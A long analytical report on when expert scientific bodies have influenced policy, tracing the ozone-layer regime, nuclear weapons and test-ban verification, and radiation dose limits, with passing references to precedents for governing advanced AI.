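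Then the case for action seemed to weaken. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that CFCs would eventually destroy about 16 percent of the ozone layer, but by 1984 it had lowered its estimate to 2 to 4 percent. In 1982 some American delegates at international talks said they would not have banned aerosols if they had known in 1977 what they had since learned. The United States changed course again in 1983, after the EPA got a new head, and asked other countries to copy its aerosol ban, which would have cost Americans almost nothing. The Europeans refused, so the Vienna Convention of March 1985 committed governments to research and cooperation but not to cuts.

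Two months later, British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by about 40 percent since 1957. Nobody had predicted this, and researchers disagreed over whether chlorine, air currents or the sun was responsible. In a 1986 assessment led by NASA and the WMO, scientists concluded that continued growth in CFCs would cause large ozone losses. Serious negotiations began that December. On 16 September 1987, governments signed a protocol in Montreal that required industrial countries to cut CFCs by 50 percent by 1998 and, from 1992, to freeze their use of halons, a related group of chemicals found in fire extinguishers.

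That same month, research aircraft were still flying into the ozone hole to find its cause. The Ozone Trends Panel, a group of scientists convened by NASA, reported on 15 March 1988 that CFCs were the main cause and that ozone was also thinning over the populated northern hemisphere. The Senate had approved the protocol the day before. The panel's report came six months after the Montreal agreement, so it could not have helped bring it about, although Sunstein lists the panel among the assessments that did.

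The panel's report very likely prompted DuPont's decision to stop making CFCs. On 4 March 1988 the company's chairman told three senators that the evidence did not call for dramatic cuts. On 24 March, nine days after the panel reported, DuPont said it would stop making CFCs altogether. Its costs and competitors can hardly have changed in those three weeks. The protocol may also have helped, because it already guaranteed DuPont a growing market for substitutes. In June 1990, in London, governments agreed to end CFC production in industrial countries by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996.

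### Panels and adjustments

Governments could tighten the cuts this quickly because the protocol requires its parties to review the controls at least every four years, starting in 1990, using expert assessments of the science, environmental effects, technology and economics. Three panels now carry out these assessments. The Scientific Assessment Panel covers the atmosphere, the Environmental Effects Assessment Panel covers harm to people, crops and ecosystems, and the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel covers substitutes and their cost.

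Governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, but not the ozone panels'. Hundreds of experts contributed to the 2026 science report, and its final meeting in Geneva was a meeting of authors, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026). In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) mention the science panel alongside the IPCC as a precedent for a commission on advanced AI.

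The parties can respond to the panels' reports with an "adjustment", which changes the size or date of a cut for any chemical the protocol already controls. If they cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can decide, provided it includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. An adjustment binds every party, including those that voted against it, about six months after notification, and no parliament has to ratify it. The parties used an adjustment in London to phase out the original CFCs.

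Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. The parties adopted one in Kigali in 2016 to control hydrofluorocarbons, which replaced CFCs in many uses and turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) says the amendment commits countries to cut hydrofluorocarbon use by 80 percent by 2047.

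Climate negotiators have no equivalent of the adjustment procedure. Even if an IPCC report persuades every government that the existing cuts are too small, they must still negotiate new ones and get them approved at home. In the ozone regime, new assessments go on a regular schedule to a body that can tighten the cuts in response.

### How much did the science and the hole explain?

The science in 1987 was strong enough to make action reasonable, though it underestimated future ozone loss. Negotiators settled on a 50 percent cut as a compromise between an American proposal for 95 percent and a European one for a freeze. Models at the time suggested that a 50 percent cut would leave only minimal ozone loss, but they omitted reactions on the surface of polar clouds, which turned out to produce the hole. Governments therefore adopted a target that was too weak and corrected it three years later.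 If they had waited until the cause of the hole was known, they would have lost perhaps a year or two and might have missed the political opportunity for an agreement.

The strength of the science also cannot explain why governments disagreed, because British and American officials read much the same papers. In 1985 European leaders accused the United States of "scare-mongering", and in 1987 Britain, France and Italy still urged caution.

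The ozone hole looks like a good example of a focusing event, though an odd one, because the news came suddenly after the hole had been growing for years over a continent where almost nobody lives. According to NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum* (2026), the lowest ozone reading of the season fell from 194 Dobson units (the standard measure of ozone) in 1979 to 124 in 1985.

The ozone hole was discovered too late to explain the aerosol bans, the American change of course in 1983 or the Vienna Convention. The discovery came early enough to have affected the Montreal Protocol, and according to a study that Sunstein quotes, it "dramatically transformed the politics of the international negotiations". But Richard Benedick, who led the American delegation, wrote that the talks relied on forecasts for the global ozone layer because nobody could yet say what the hole meant. Both accounts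 could be right if the hole worried the public and ministers while their delegates argued about the global forecasts. The hole probably made a treaty more likely, but it doesn't explain why Britain, whose scientists had found it, remained among the most reluctant countries.

### Engineers and substitutes

Edward Parson, who wrote a history of the ozone negotiations, gives much of the credit to the technology panel. Its members included engineers from companies that used CFCs to make refrigerators, foams and electronics, and they knew which uses their firms could give up. Electronics makers found they could clean circuit boards with water-based solutions, or change the soldering so the boards needed no cleaning. When producers warned that a use was essential, the panel could check with the people who did the work. The engineers also took what they learned back to their own companies.

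The panel first reported in 1989, so it can't explain the 1987 Montreal Protocol, but it could help explain the London phase-out and the faster cuts that followed. Ministers are more likely to ban a chemical when the industry's own engineers have told them that companies can manage without it.

The producers' behaviour is the better evidence on substitutes for 1987. American industry began to support international limits in 1986, apparently because its work on substitutes was going well. European officials suspected that American firms had already developed substitutes in secret. Sunstein thinks the reasons for the shift remain unclear, but adds that CFCs weren't especially profitable and that DuPont probably expected to beat its foreign rivals in a market for replacements. The aerosol ban had also left American firms with less to lose and more reason to innovate. Regulation was thus partly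 responsible for the substitutes that made further regulation easy, so their availability wasn't just good luck for the negotiators.

### What the treaty was worth to the United States

Sunstein argues that governments acted on their own national costs and benefits. He reproduces the EPA's estimates for the United States from the late 1980s, in billions of 1985 dollars, with forecasts of how much ozone the world would lose:

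| | No controls | United States acts alone | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits to the United States | – | 1,373 | 3,575 |
| Costs to the United States | – | 21 | 21 |
| Ozone loss by 2050 | 15.7% | 10.4% | 1.9% |
| Ozone loss by 2100 | 50% | 49% | 1.2% |

Most of the benefit came from avoiding skin cancer. The EPA expected more than five million Americans to die from it by 2165 without controls, and about 200,000 with a 50 percent cut. Forecasts that far ahead are uncertain, and the agency wanted the treaty. But the estimated benefits were about 170 times the costs, so the treaty would have been worth it even if the EPA had exaggerated the benefits a hundredfold.

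By contrast, the Kyoto Protocol's costs to the United States far exceeded its benefits in the prominent analyses that Sunstein cites, such as one by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer. Some of the most influential found that the country would lose even if every party complied. Studies from the Clinton years estimated lower costs, but many officials in that administration did not believe them. Sunstein doesn't endorse any of these estimates, and some economists thought they understated the harm from climate change. He argues that American politicians of both parties believed Kyoto was a bad deal and voted accordingly.

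This explanation fits the American record well, though the cost-benefit studies probably did not create the American position. The United States was already asking for deep cuts when Reagan's sceptical budget office began to fight the EPA over them in 1987. A study by the president's Council of Economic Advisers then found that the benefits far outweighed the costs, which helped settle the argument in the EPA's favour. Parson thinks the most important factor behind the 50 percent cut was a group of activist American officials who took an extreme position and held it for months against growing opposition. The favourable findings would have made that position much easier to hold.

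Britain fits this explanation less well. Ozone loss also put Britons at risk of skin cancer, so a government that weighed national costs and benefits should have wanted the treaty too. But the British government listened to Imperial Chemical Industries, one of the world's largest CFC producers, whose exports earned the country foreign currency. The government changed its position around the time the company saw that it could profit from substitutes. Costs to a few large firms seem to predict government policy better than costs to the nation do. In the United States, company and national interests happened to coincide.

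Daniel Magraw (2008), an environmental lawyer, objected that Sunstein underestimates how many more activities cause climate change than ozone depletion, and how much more governments must do about it. His complaint about emphasis is fair, but these differences mostly explain why the costs of the two problems differ. CFCs had few producers and limited uses, while fossil fuels powered most of the world economy. Peter Orszag and Terry Dinan (2008), both then at the Congressional Budget Office, noted that cheaper ways of cutting emissions would do little to change which countries gain most from the cuts. A government that expects mild damage at home could therefore still hold back.

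The comparison shows that a scientific consensus can do only so much alone. Scientists supplied most of the benefits side of the American cost-benefit calculation, since without Molina and Rowland nobody would have known there were deaths to avoid. They could say little about the costs, which depended on engineers, firms and earlier regulations. The benefits of cutting CFCs exceeded the costs by so much that a rough consensus was enough, and doubling the estimated harm would not have changed the decision. The estimated harm to Americans from climate change would have had to be much higher for the Senate to consider Kyoto worthwhile, and greater confidence in the same estimate would not have helped.

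### Getting everyone else to join

The United States stood to gain by acting alone, but it needed a treaty to make the gain last. Without one, growing use of CFCs elsewhere would have cancelled almost everything American cuts had achieved by 2100, as the last row of the table shows. Poorer countries used few CFCs in 1987, but they wanted refrigerators, and factories could move to wherever the rules did not apply.

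The protocol dealt with this partly through trade. Its parties may not buy CFCs from countries outside the treaty or sell to them, and they agreed to restrict trade in products containing CFCs. As more countries joined, those outside had fewer places to buy CFCs or sell refrigerators. The economist Scott Barrett puts more weight than Sunstein does on this enforcement and on the risk that production would move elsewhere. DuPont wanted as many countries as possible in the treaty because it did not want to give up CFCs and then lose customers to a foreign producer.

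The parties also gave developing countries ten extra years before their cuts began. China and India still stayed out, pointing out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people had used over 90 percent of its CFCs. They joined in 1991 and 1992, after the London meeting had created a fund to pay the extra costs of switching. The trade restrictions had only just begun to apply, so the dates don't show whether the restrictions or the fund persuaded them, but both countries had openly asked for the money. The fund received a record $965 million for 2024–2026, and the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, estimates that it needs at least $1.23 billion for the following three years, as KT Press reports.

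Every country has now ratified the Montreal Protocol. The Kyoto Protocol had no comparable trade restrictions and set no binding emission limits for developing countries, so an American company could reasonably fear that its cuts would benefit a competitor in China.

### Is the ozone layer recovering?

Countries have phased out more than 99 percent of the ozone-depleting substances that the protocol controls, which puts the protocol at level 5, a change in conduct. The atmosphere responds slowly because CFCs last for decades. Since 2000, levels of these substances in the Antarctic stratosphere have fallen about a third of the way back to where they were before the ozone hole appeared.

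The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor guide to progress. The 2025 hole was among the smallest since the early 1990s, while the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026) attributes the size of the 2026 hole to an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of winds that traps cold air over Antarctica. The hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if chlorine had been at its 2000 levels.

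WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that the last complete scientific assessment, from 2022, projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if policies stay in place. The next assessment is due in full at the end of 2026. Recovery may come later than projected because the protocol exempts chemicals that factories use up in making other products. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) explains that governments allowed this exemption because they assumed only 0.5 percent of the chemicals would escape. Such use grew by 163 percent between 2000 and 2024. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports the study's estimate that the emissions will delay recovery outside the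 polar regions by about seven years.

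## When did scientists' advice change nuclear weapons policy?

The ozone panels advised governments that mostly stood to gain from cutting CFCs. Nuclear weapons are a harder case, because a government that gives them up or declines to build them may fear becoming vulnerable to a rival. Physicists had built the atomic bomb and had access to presidents, yet the US government rewrote their boldest advice in 1946 and rejected it in 1950. Scientists had more influence later, mainly when they worked on the narrower problem of detecting secret nuclear tests.

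### The plan for international control

In January 1946 the US Secretary of State, James Byrnes, asked his deputy, Dean Acheson, to propose a policy on the international control of atomic energy. Acheson's committee gave the work to five consultants led by David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company. One of them, J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of the Los Alamos laboratory, provided the physics expertise. The State Department published their plan as *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

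The consultants thought inspectors alone could not stop a country from building bombs. They proposed a UN agency, the Atomic Development Authority, that would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could help make a weapon. Countries could still operate power stations under licence. The authority would also do its own weapons research because, as Los Alamos National Laboratory explains, an agency that only enforced rules would not know enough to recognise new threats. It would spread its plants among many countries so that no country would have a big head start if the arrangement collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs and factories in stages.

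Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call this the most detailed American proposal of the period but point out a technical mistake. The consultants hoped to "denature" uranium and plutonium by mixing in another isotope, so that the material could fuel a reactor but not a bomb. Other scientists soon correctly called the idea impractical.

The plan ran into political trouble before the denaturing problem could matter. On 17 March, the day Acheson forwarded the report, President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal at the UN. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's plan. He announced his own version on 14 June. Under it, countries that broke the rules were sure to be punished, and no member of the Security Council could veto the punishment. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*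 treats enforcement as his one major change. Zaidi and Dafoe list others that help to explain Soviet suspicion. The Soviet Union would have had to open its resources to a survey as a first step, while the United States gave up very little, so the Americans could have abandoned the process halfway while losing little.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order: countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, then discuss controls. On 30 December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission voted ten to none to adopt a report containing Baruch's proposals, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a newspaper story of the day in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

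Stalin started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, Gromyko was certain forty years later that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his. If Gromyko was right, the consultants' original plan would have failed too. Soviet diplomats described Baruch's plan as an attempt to cement American dominance, and a study by Boudreaux and colleagues, cited by Hatz (2025) in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, concludes that the Soviet Union rejected it for that reason. Zaidi and Dafoe think the failure had more than enough causes, and that by the middle of 1946 the American government was negotiating only for propaganda.

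The Soviet archives contain one sign of scientific influence. In October 1946 the physicist Dmitri Skobeltsyn, who advised the Soviet delegation, warned his superiors that they looked weak because they seemed to oppose any verification. About two weeks later Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary, and in November he approved adding inspections to the Soviet proposal. The advice apparently changed what Soviet diplomats said, but the bomb programme continued.

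American scientists were famous but had little control over events. Zaidi and Dafoe describe them as unprepared both for Baruch's appointment and for the discovery of a Soviet spy ring early in 1946, which made sharing knowledge look dangerous. Many Americans believed there was a single "atomic secret" that the country could keep, and scientists had limited success convincing them that the basic physics was already public.

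### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. In response, Lewis Strauss, one of the five members of the US Atomic Energy Commission, called for an intensive effort to build a hydrogen bomb, then known as the "Super". The commission asked its General Advisory Committee, which Oppenheimer chaired, for advice. Eight of the committee's nine members met in Washington at the end of October.

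The General Advisory Committee (1949) unanimously declined to endorse a high-priority programme to build the hydrogen bomb. It warned that only a full test could show whether a design worked, but thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. It objected mainly on moral grounds, because the bomb's power would have no upper limit and using it would kill enormous numbers of civilians. Six members wanted the United States to renounce the bomb unconditionally. The physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi preferred to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it, and thought existing methods could probably detect a test by any country that cheated.

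The committee agreed on a policy, but its technical finding arguably strengthened the case for building the bomb, because if Americans could probably build it in five years, perhaps the Soviets could too. The agreement was also recent. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) shows that Oppenheimer had written on 21 October that it would be "folly" to oppose exploring the weapon. On the Saturday of the meeting Fermi and Rabi still leaned towards going ahead, and on the Sunday they signed a statement calling the bomb evil. Several witnesses credited the change to James Conant, the president of Harvard. He had firmly opposed the bomb early in October, but he too had endorsed work on it before the Soviet test. Strauss later reminded Truman that some of the committee's members had once recommended the Super.

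The committee was united, but other equally eminent scientists disagreed with it. Edward Teller wanted an all-out programme, and Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez told the chairman of the congressional atomic energy committee that the Soviets might already be ahead. Truman therefore received conflicting scientific advice.

The Atomic Energy Commission split three to two against the bomb. In its memorandum, published in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, the commission wrote that it could not finally resolve the question. But the Joint Chiefs of Staff held, in a paper the State Department later published, that the military case "decisively" outweighed any social, psychological or moral objections.

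Acheson, by then Secretary of State, had the deciding voice on Truman's three-man advisory committee. After listening to Oppenheimer, he asked how anyone could persuade "a paranoid adversary" to disarm by example. This question was central to the dispute, because the case for restraint depended partly on how Stalin would react, and physicists had no special expertise in predicting that.

The committee's best answer was that the United States would be safe even if Stalin did build the Super, because it could retaliate with the atomic bombs it already had. Lee DuBridge, a physicist on the committee, calculated that a weapon with 1,000 times the energy would flatten only about 100 times the area, because the area destroyed grows with the two-thirds power of the energy. He thought thirty atomic bombs would do as well against any realistic target. Each Super would also use up material and reactor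 time that could have produced about eight atomic bombs. After allowing for other costs, he estimated that the Super would be only two or three times cheaper per square mile destroyed.

The Joint Chiefs thought it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union alone to have the hydrogen bomb. Their judgment was partly about fear and prestige, so DuBridge's calculations could not show whether it was right.

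Secrecy weakened the scientists' position. In November 1949 Truman barred government employees and scientific advisers from discussing the hydrogen bomb in public, so they could not find out whether voters shared their objections. In a poll taken around the time of the decision, 73 percent favoured building the bomb and 18 percent opposed it. But about half the respondents preferred to seek an agreement with the Soviet Union first, which was close to what Fermi and Rabi had proposed, so a public debate might have helped their proposal.

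On 31 January 1950 the three-man committee recommended going ahead, and Truman agreed in a seven-minute meeting. Galison and Bernstein regard his decision as virtually inevitable by then, given his own leanings, pressure from Congress and his trust in Acheson. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb in November 1952. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission withdrew Oppenheimer's security clearance, after an inquiry in which his opposition to the bomb counted against him. Later advisers almost certainly understood that opposing a weapon could be held against them too.

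### The Conference of Experts

Fermi and Rabi's point about detecting tests from a distance became central once governments began to discuss a test ban. Fallout had made the issue urgent. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific contaminated Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and studies of radiation then gave the public more reasons to worry. But the American government would not accept a ban unless it could catch violations, and the Soviet government suspected that foreign inspectors would be spies.

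In the summer of 1958, scientists from the United States, Britain, France and Canada met scientists from the Soviet Union, Poland, Czechoslovakia and Romania in Geneva. Their governments had sent them to study how to detect nuclear tests, leaving aside whether to ban them. In seven weeks they agreed on detection methods, including sampling radioactive debris and recording sound and seismic waves, and designed a worldwide system of 160 to 170 control posts on land and about ten ships.

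Underground tests were the hardest to identify because they can look like earthquakes. An explosion pushes the ground outwards in every direction, while an earthquake pushes it outwards in some directions and pulls it inwards in others, so seismologists can tell them apart by the first movement on a seismograph. When the signal is weak, background noise hides that movement. The experts estimated that their system could identify about 90 percent of earthquakes as strong as a five-kiloton explosion. That would leave between 20 and 100 doubtful events a year, and inspectors would have to visit their sites.

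The day after the conference ended, President Eisenhower offered to negotiate a ban and to suspend American tests for a year. All three nuclear powers had stopped testing by early November, and none resumed until the Soviet Union did in September 1961. This was level 5 on the scale of policy effect, a change in conduct, though it was temporary. The experts deserve some credit, since Eisenhower relied on their conclusion that a control system was feasible. But he and Khrushchev were also under pressure over fallout, and both countries had just finished large series of tests, which made it easier to stop.

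The scientific agreement did not last. The experts had based much of their underground analysis on a single American explosion in 1957. When the United States fired more bombs underground in October 1958, the seismic signals were weaker than the experts had assumed. A bomb of a given size therefore resembled a smaller earthquake, and because smaller earthquakes are far more common, many more of them could be mistaken for tests. By American estimates, the Geneva system would work as intended only for explosions above roughly 20 kilotons. American theorists then calculated that a country could muffle a test by setting it off in a huge underground cavity.

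American officials presented the new seismic data in January 1959. Soviet negotiators suspected that the Americans wanted an excuse to back out, and were reluctant to discuss the data. Late that year scientists from both sides met again, failed to agree on the data, and issued separate statements. Eisenhower publicly accused the Soviet experts of following political guidance. The Americans had a sound scientific reason to revise the estimates, but the revision also suited those who opposed a ban.

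Better seismology could reduce the number of seismic events that might be either earthquakes or nuclear tests, but it could not determine how many inspections were enough. By early 1963 the Soviet Union would allow three a year on its territory and the United States wanted seven. Those numbers came from political judgments, not from the science: the Soviet government was deciding how much spying to risk, and the American government how much cheating.

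The treaty of August 1963 avoided the quarrel by leaving out underground tests. It bans tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where countries could detect them with their own equipment. Eisenhower had suggested a ban limited to the atmosphere in 1959, but the Soviet government refused. The science of detecting atmospheric tests had not changed enough by 1963 to explain why Khrushchev then agreed. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which frightened both Kennedy and Khrushchev, is a more likely reason.

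The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty was binding, and the countries that signed it stopped spreading fallout. It did much less to slow the arms race, because those countries moved their tests underground. Most of the roughly 2,000 nuclear tests in history took place after 1963.

### A network before a treaty

In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva created the Group of Scientific Experts at Sweden's suggestion. Governments asked the group to work out how countries could exchange seismic data, but did not let it consider whether a complete ban on nuclear tests was desirable. The conference itself was not negotiating such a ban at the time.

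The experts designed a network and then tested it. In 1984 stations in more than thirty countries measured seismic events and sent the figures through the WMO's weather communications system. In a second trial, in 1991, they exchanged full recordings of ground movement, so analysts could check each other's interpretations. In a third, which began in January 1995, stations sent data to a prototype centre near Washington. Each trial revealed practical faults that would not have shown up on paper, such as slow communications and inconsistent reporting. Scientists from rival countries also spent years working with the same data, which the experts of 1958 had never had the chance to do.

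When formal negotiations for a complete ban began in 1994, diplomats could adopt much of this work. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996 provides for a seismic network that is essentially the group's design, with 50 primary stations that send data continuously and 120 auxiliary stations that send it on request. The treaty adds stations that detect sound in the oceans and the air, and others that sample for radioactive particles. The inclusion of the group's design in the treaty's operative text is far stronger evidence of influence than a citation in a preamble would be.

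Political changes, not the group, created the wish for a treaty. The Cold War had ended, the Soviet Union had stopped testing in 1990 and the United States in 1992, and countries without nuclear weapons were demanding a test ban in return for extending the Non-Proliferation Treaty. By then, the experts had removed a practical excuse for delay.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has still not entered into force. By 2024, 187 countries had signed it and 178 had ratified it, but it requires ratification by all 44 countries that it lists as having nuclear technology. Nine of those ratifications are missing. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed without ratifying, and Russia withdrew its ratification in November 2023.

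Most of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's monitoring network operates even though the treaty is not in force, and it detected all six of North Korea's declared tests between 2006 and 2017. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, partly over doubts about verification. The National Academy of Sciences reviewed the technical questions in 2002 and 2012 and was reassuring about detecting militarily significant tests, but the Senate has not voted again. Some senators had been sincerely concerned about verification, but others thought the United States might one day need to test, and better monitoring could not answer that objection.

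### Pugwash and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

Scientists also tried to influence governments through private meetings. The best known are the Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957 in the Canadian village of Pugwash and brought together researchers from both sides of the Cold War. Participants had no power to negotiate, but they could discuss ideas that a diplomat would have needed permission to mention, and some also advised their governments.

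The strongest claim for Pugwash's influence concerns the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit defences against nuclear missiles. The reasoning was that if one country builds defences, its rival can restore its ability to retaliate by building more missiles, which is often cheaper, so both may end up with more weapons and no more safety. In a crisis, a country with defences might also be tempted to strike first and rely on them to stop any missiles the other side had left.

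At a Pugwash conference in India in 1964, Jack Ruina, an American electrical engineer, and the physicist Murray Gell-Mann presented a paper arguing for limits on missile defences. Soviet participants were unconvinced. In June 1967 the US Defense Secretary, Robert McNamara, made the same case to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, who thought it immoral to limit defence. Yet Soviet negotiators were ready to limit missile defences soon after formal talks opened in November 1969.

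The political scientist Emanuel Adler, writing in 1992, attributed the change to American strategists and scientists who had worked out the theory of arms control around 1960. He argued that they first persuaded their own government and that their ideas then spread to the Soviet Union. In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), Matthew Evangelista credits Soviet scientists such as Mikhail Millionshchikov and Lev Artsimovich, who heard the American arguments at Pugwash and in a smaller Soviet-American study group. He points out that in a centralised state, outsiders found it hard to reach the leadership, but an insider who reached it could have great influence.

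Sceptics reply that Soviet leaders had sufficient reason to limit missile defences whether or not they accepted the theory. Their defences around Moscow worked poorly, the United States was ahead in radar and computers, and in August 1969 the US Senate narrowly allowed an American system to proceed, so the Soviet Union was about to lose a race to build defences. Much of the evidence for Pugwash's influence also comes from participants, who had an interest in believing that the meetings mattered.

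Andrei Sakharov's case also supports the sceptics. Sakharov, who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, wrote to the leadership in July 1967 urging it to accept an American proposal for a moratorium on missile defences. He had not attended the Pugwash conferences, so a Soviet weapons scientist could evidently reach the same conclusion without them. The leaders ignored him and changed their position only after the military balance and the American programme had given them more reason to.

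Pugwash probably made the theory familiar in Moscow, so when Soviet leaders wanted a limit, they had advisers who could explain and defend one. It is much harder to show that they would have refused the treaty without Pugwash. The scientists' influence is easier to trace in a smaller case from the test-ban talks. In September 1962, American and Soviet scientists at a Pugwash meeting in London proposed sealed, automatic seismic stations, and in December Khrushchev offered to accept three of them on Soviet soil. The 1963 treaty then made the stations unnecessary.

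### Nuclear winter and a new UN panel

In 1983 five American scientists, including the astronomer Carl Sagan, calculated that smoke from cities burning in a nuclear war could block enough sunlight to freeze the interiors of continents. Later models gave milder cooling, and researchers still disagree about how much smoke would reach the stratosphere. But even moderate cooling could ruin harvests in countries that took no part in the war.

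Mikhail Gorbachev later said that research on nuclear winter had encouraged him to seek disarmament. He may well have meant it, but the Soviet economy was also weak and he wanted better relations with the West. The Pentagon considered the same research in 1985 and concluded that it strengthened the case for deterrence and missile defence. Both governments could take the research seriously and fit it to the policy they already preferred.

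In December 2024, the UN General Assembly commissioned its first assessment of the effects of nuclear war since the 1980s. A panel of 21 scientists will examine the physical and social effects, from the first days to decades afterwards, and from local to planetary scale. It is due to report in 2027. In the committee vote in November 2024, 144 countries voted in favour, 30 abstained, and France, Russia and Britain voted against. Britain argued that nobody needs a new panel to know that nuclear war would be devastating. But a country far from any likely target may not know how a war would affect its food supply.

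## How did expert bodies come to shape nuclear-safety rules?

Most of the world's radiation workers, from hospital radiographers to power-station welders, have a legal dose limit that an independent commission of experts proposed in 1990. Experts who proposed dose limits mostly had to persuade regulators, who had similar training and sometimes sat on the same committees, whereas scientists who opposed the hydrogen bomb had to change a president's mind. Experts have had less influence over reactor safety, because safer designs are expensive and governments do not want foreigners deciding whether their plants may run.

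### From a risk estimate to a law

Four kinds of body divide the work of radiation protection. The UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR), which the General Assembly created in 1955 amid alarm about fallout, estimates how much harm a given dose of radiation does. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), founded in 1928, then recommends dose limits. It chooses its own members and has no power over governments. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) turns the recommendations into standards, which are written like regulations but are mostly voluntary. Employers have to obey a limit only when a legislature or national regulator adopts it.

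This arrangement separates estimating the size of a risk from deciding how much risk is acceptable. A government can therefore reject a limit without disputing the cancer statistics.

The dose limit for workers shows how the process works. Radiation doses are measured in millisieverts (mSv), and people receive two or three a year from natural sources. In 1977 the ICRP recommended that no worker receive more than 50 mSv a year. The main evidence on cancer came from survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Researchers have tracked their health since 1950. In the 1980s physicists recalculated the survivors' doses, and more cancers appeared as the survivors aged. UNSCEAR reviewed this evidence in 1986 and 1988. *ICRP Risks document*, a paper for the ICRP, then concluded that each unit of dose had done somewhat more harm than researchers had thought, and that the evidence called for new risk estimates.

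The ICRP also changed how it projected the survivors' risks over the rest of their lives. Its estimate of a worker's chance of dying from radiation-induced cancer rose from about 1 percent per sievert (1,000 mSv) to about 4 percent. Someone who received 50 mSv every year from age 18 to 65 would accumulate 2.35 sieverts. That person's chance of dying from the exposure would be a little over 2 percent by the old estimate and more than 9 percent by the new one. At 20 mSv a year, it would be just under 4 percent by the new estimate.

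The ICRP had to judge which of these risks a worker should have to bear, because the survivors' data could not determine that. In November 1990 it recommended limiting workers' doses to an average of 20 mSv a year over five years, with no more than 50 mSv in any single year. A worker at the new limit faced a higher estimated risk than the ICRP had once attributed to the old limit. Few workers receive doses near the limit, but the example shows how much judgment went into a number that looks purely scientific.

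When to change the limits was also a matter of judgment. In 1987 the ICRP said the new evidence did not yet justify changing them. Later that year Britain's National Radiological Protection Board advised employers to keep average doses below 15 mSv. This advice came before the ICRP's 1990 recommendation, so the board seems to have been responding to the same evidence. The two bodies were connected, though. ICRP's *1990 Recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection* (1991) includes Roger Clarke, the board's director, and John Dunster, his predecessor, in its membership list.

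In 1996 the IAEA and several other international organisations put the new worker limit in their joint safety standards. The same year, the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) put it in a directive that gave member states until May 2000 to change their laws. According to the ICRP, nearly all countries adopted its 1990 limits in national legislation. This is level 4 (binding rules) on the scale of policy effect. The limit is easy to trace because the number appears in the operative text at every stage.

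Europe had a legal reason to act on the advice. The Euratom Treaty of 1957 requires the community to set basic radiation standards after consulting scientific experts, and member countries must then follow those standards. Even so, twelve years passed between UNSCEAR's 1988 report and the deadline for European countries to comply. Britain's Climate Change Act later gave expert advice a similar route into law.

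### Why the United States kept 50

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was rewriting its own rules when the ICRP changed its advice. In 1991 the NRC adopted the ICRP's lower limit for the public, which had fallen from 5 mSv a year to 1, but kept its own limit of 50 mSv a year for workers. It argued that workers' average doses were already well below both its limit and the ICRP's lower one, because its rules required companies to keep exposure "as low as is reasonably achievable" (ALARA).

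In 2008, NRC staff recommended that the agency align its rules with the ICRP's latest advice. At a meeting in 2009, American officials asked how much it had "cost" other countries to adopt the ICRP's 1990 recommendations, which led to a study by the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2019). In 2012, the NRC's commissioners refused to let staff prepare a case for a lower dose limit for workers. The NRC invited comments on other changes in 2014 and received about 3,000 form letters and 90 individual comments. Most commenters opposed the revision, largely because they doubted that the safety benefits justified the costs. The NRC dropped the project in 2016.

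None of this required disputing the survivors' data. Since most American workers received far less than 20 mSv, a lower limit would have cost most employers little but also protected few people. Those few had the highest doses and the most to gain. European regulators had the same risk estimates and decided that protecting these workers justified a lower limit.

### The American review of the dose model

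In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to radiation dose and that even the smallest dose carries some risk. His executive order said the model lacked a sound scientific basis and told the agency to consider fixed limits instead.

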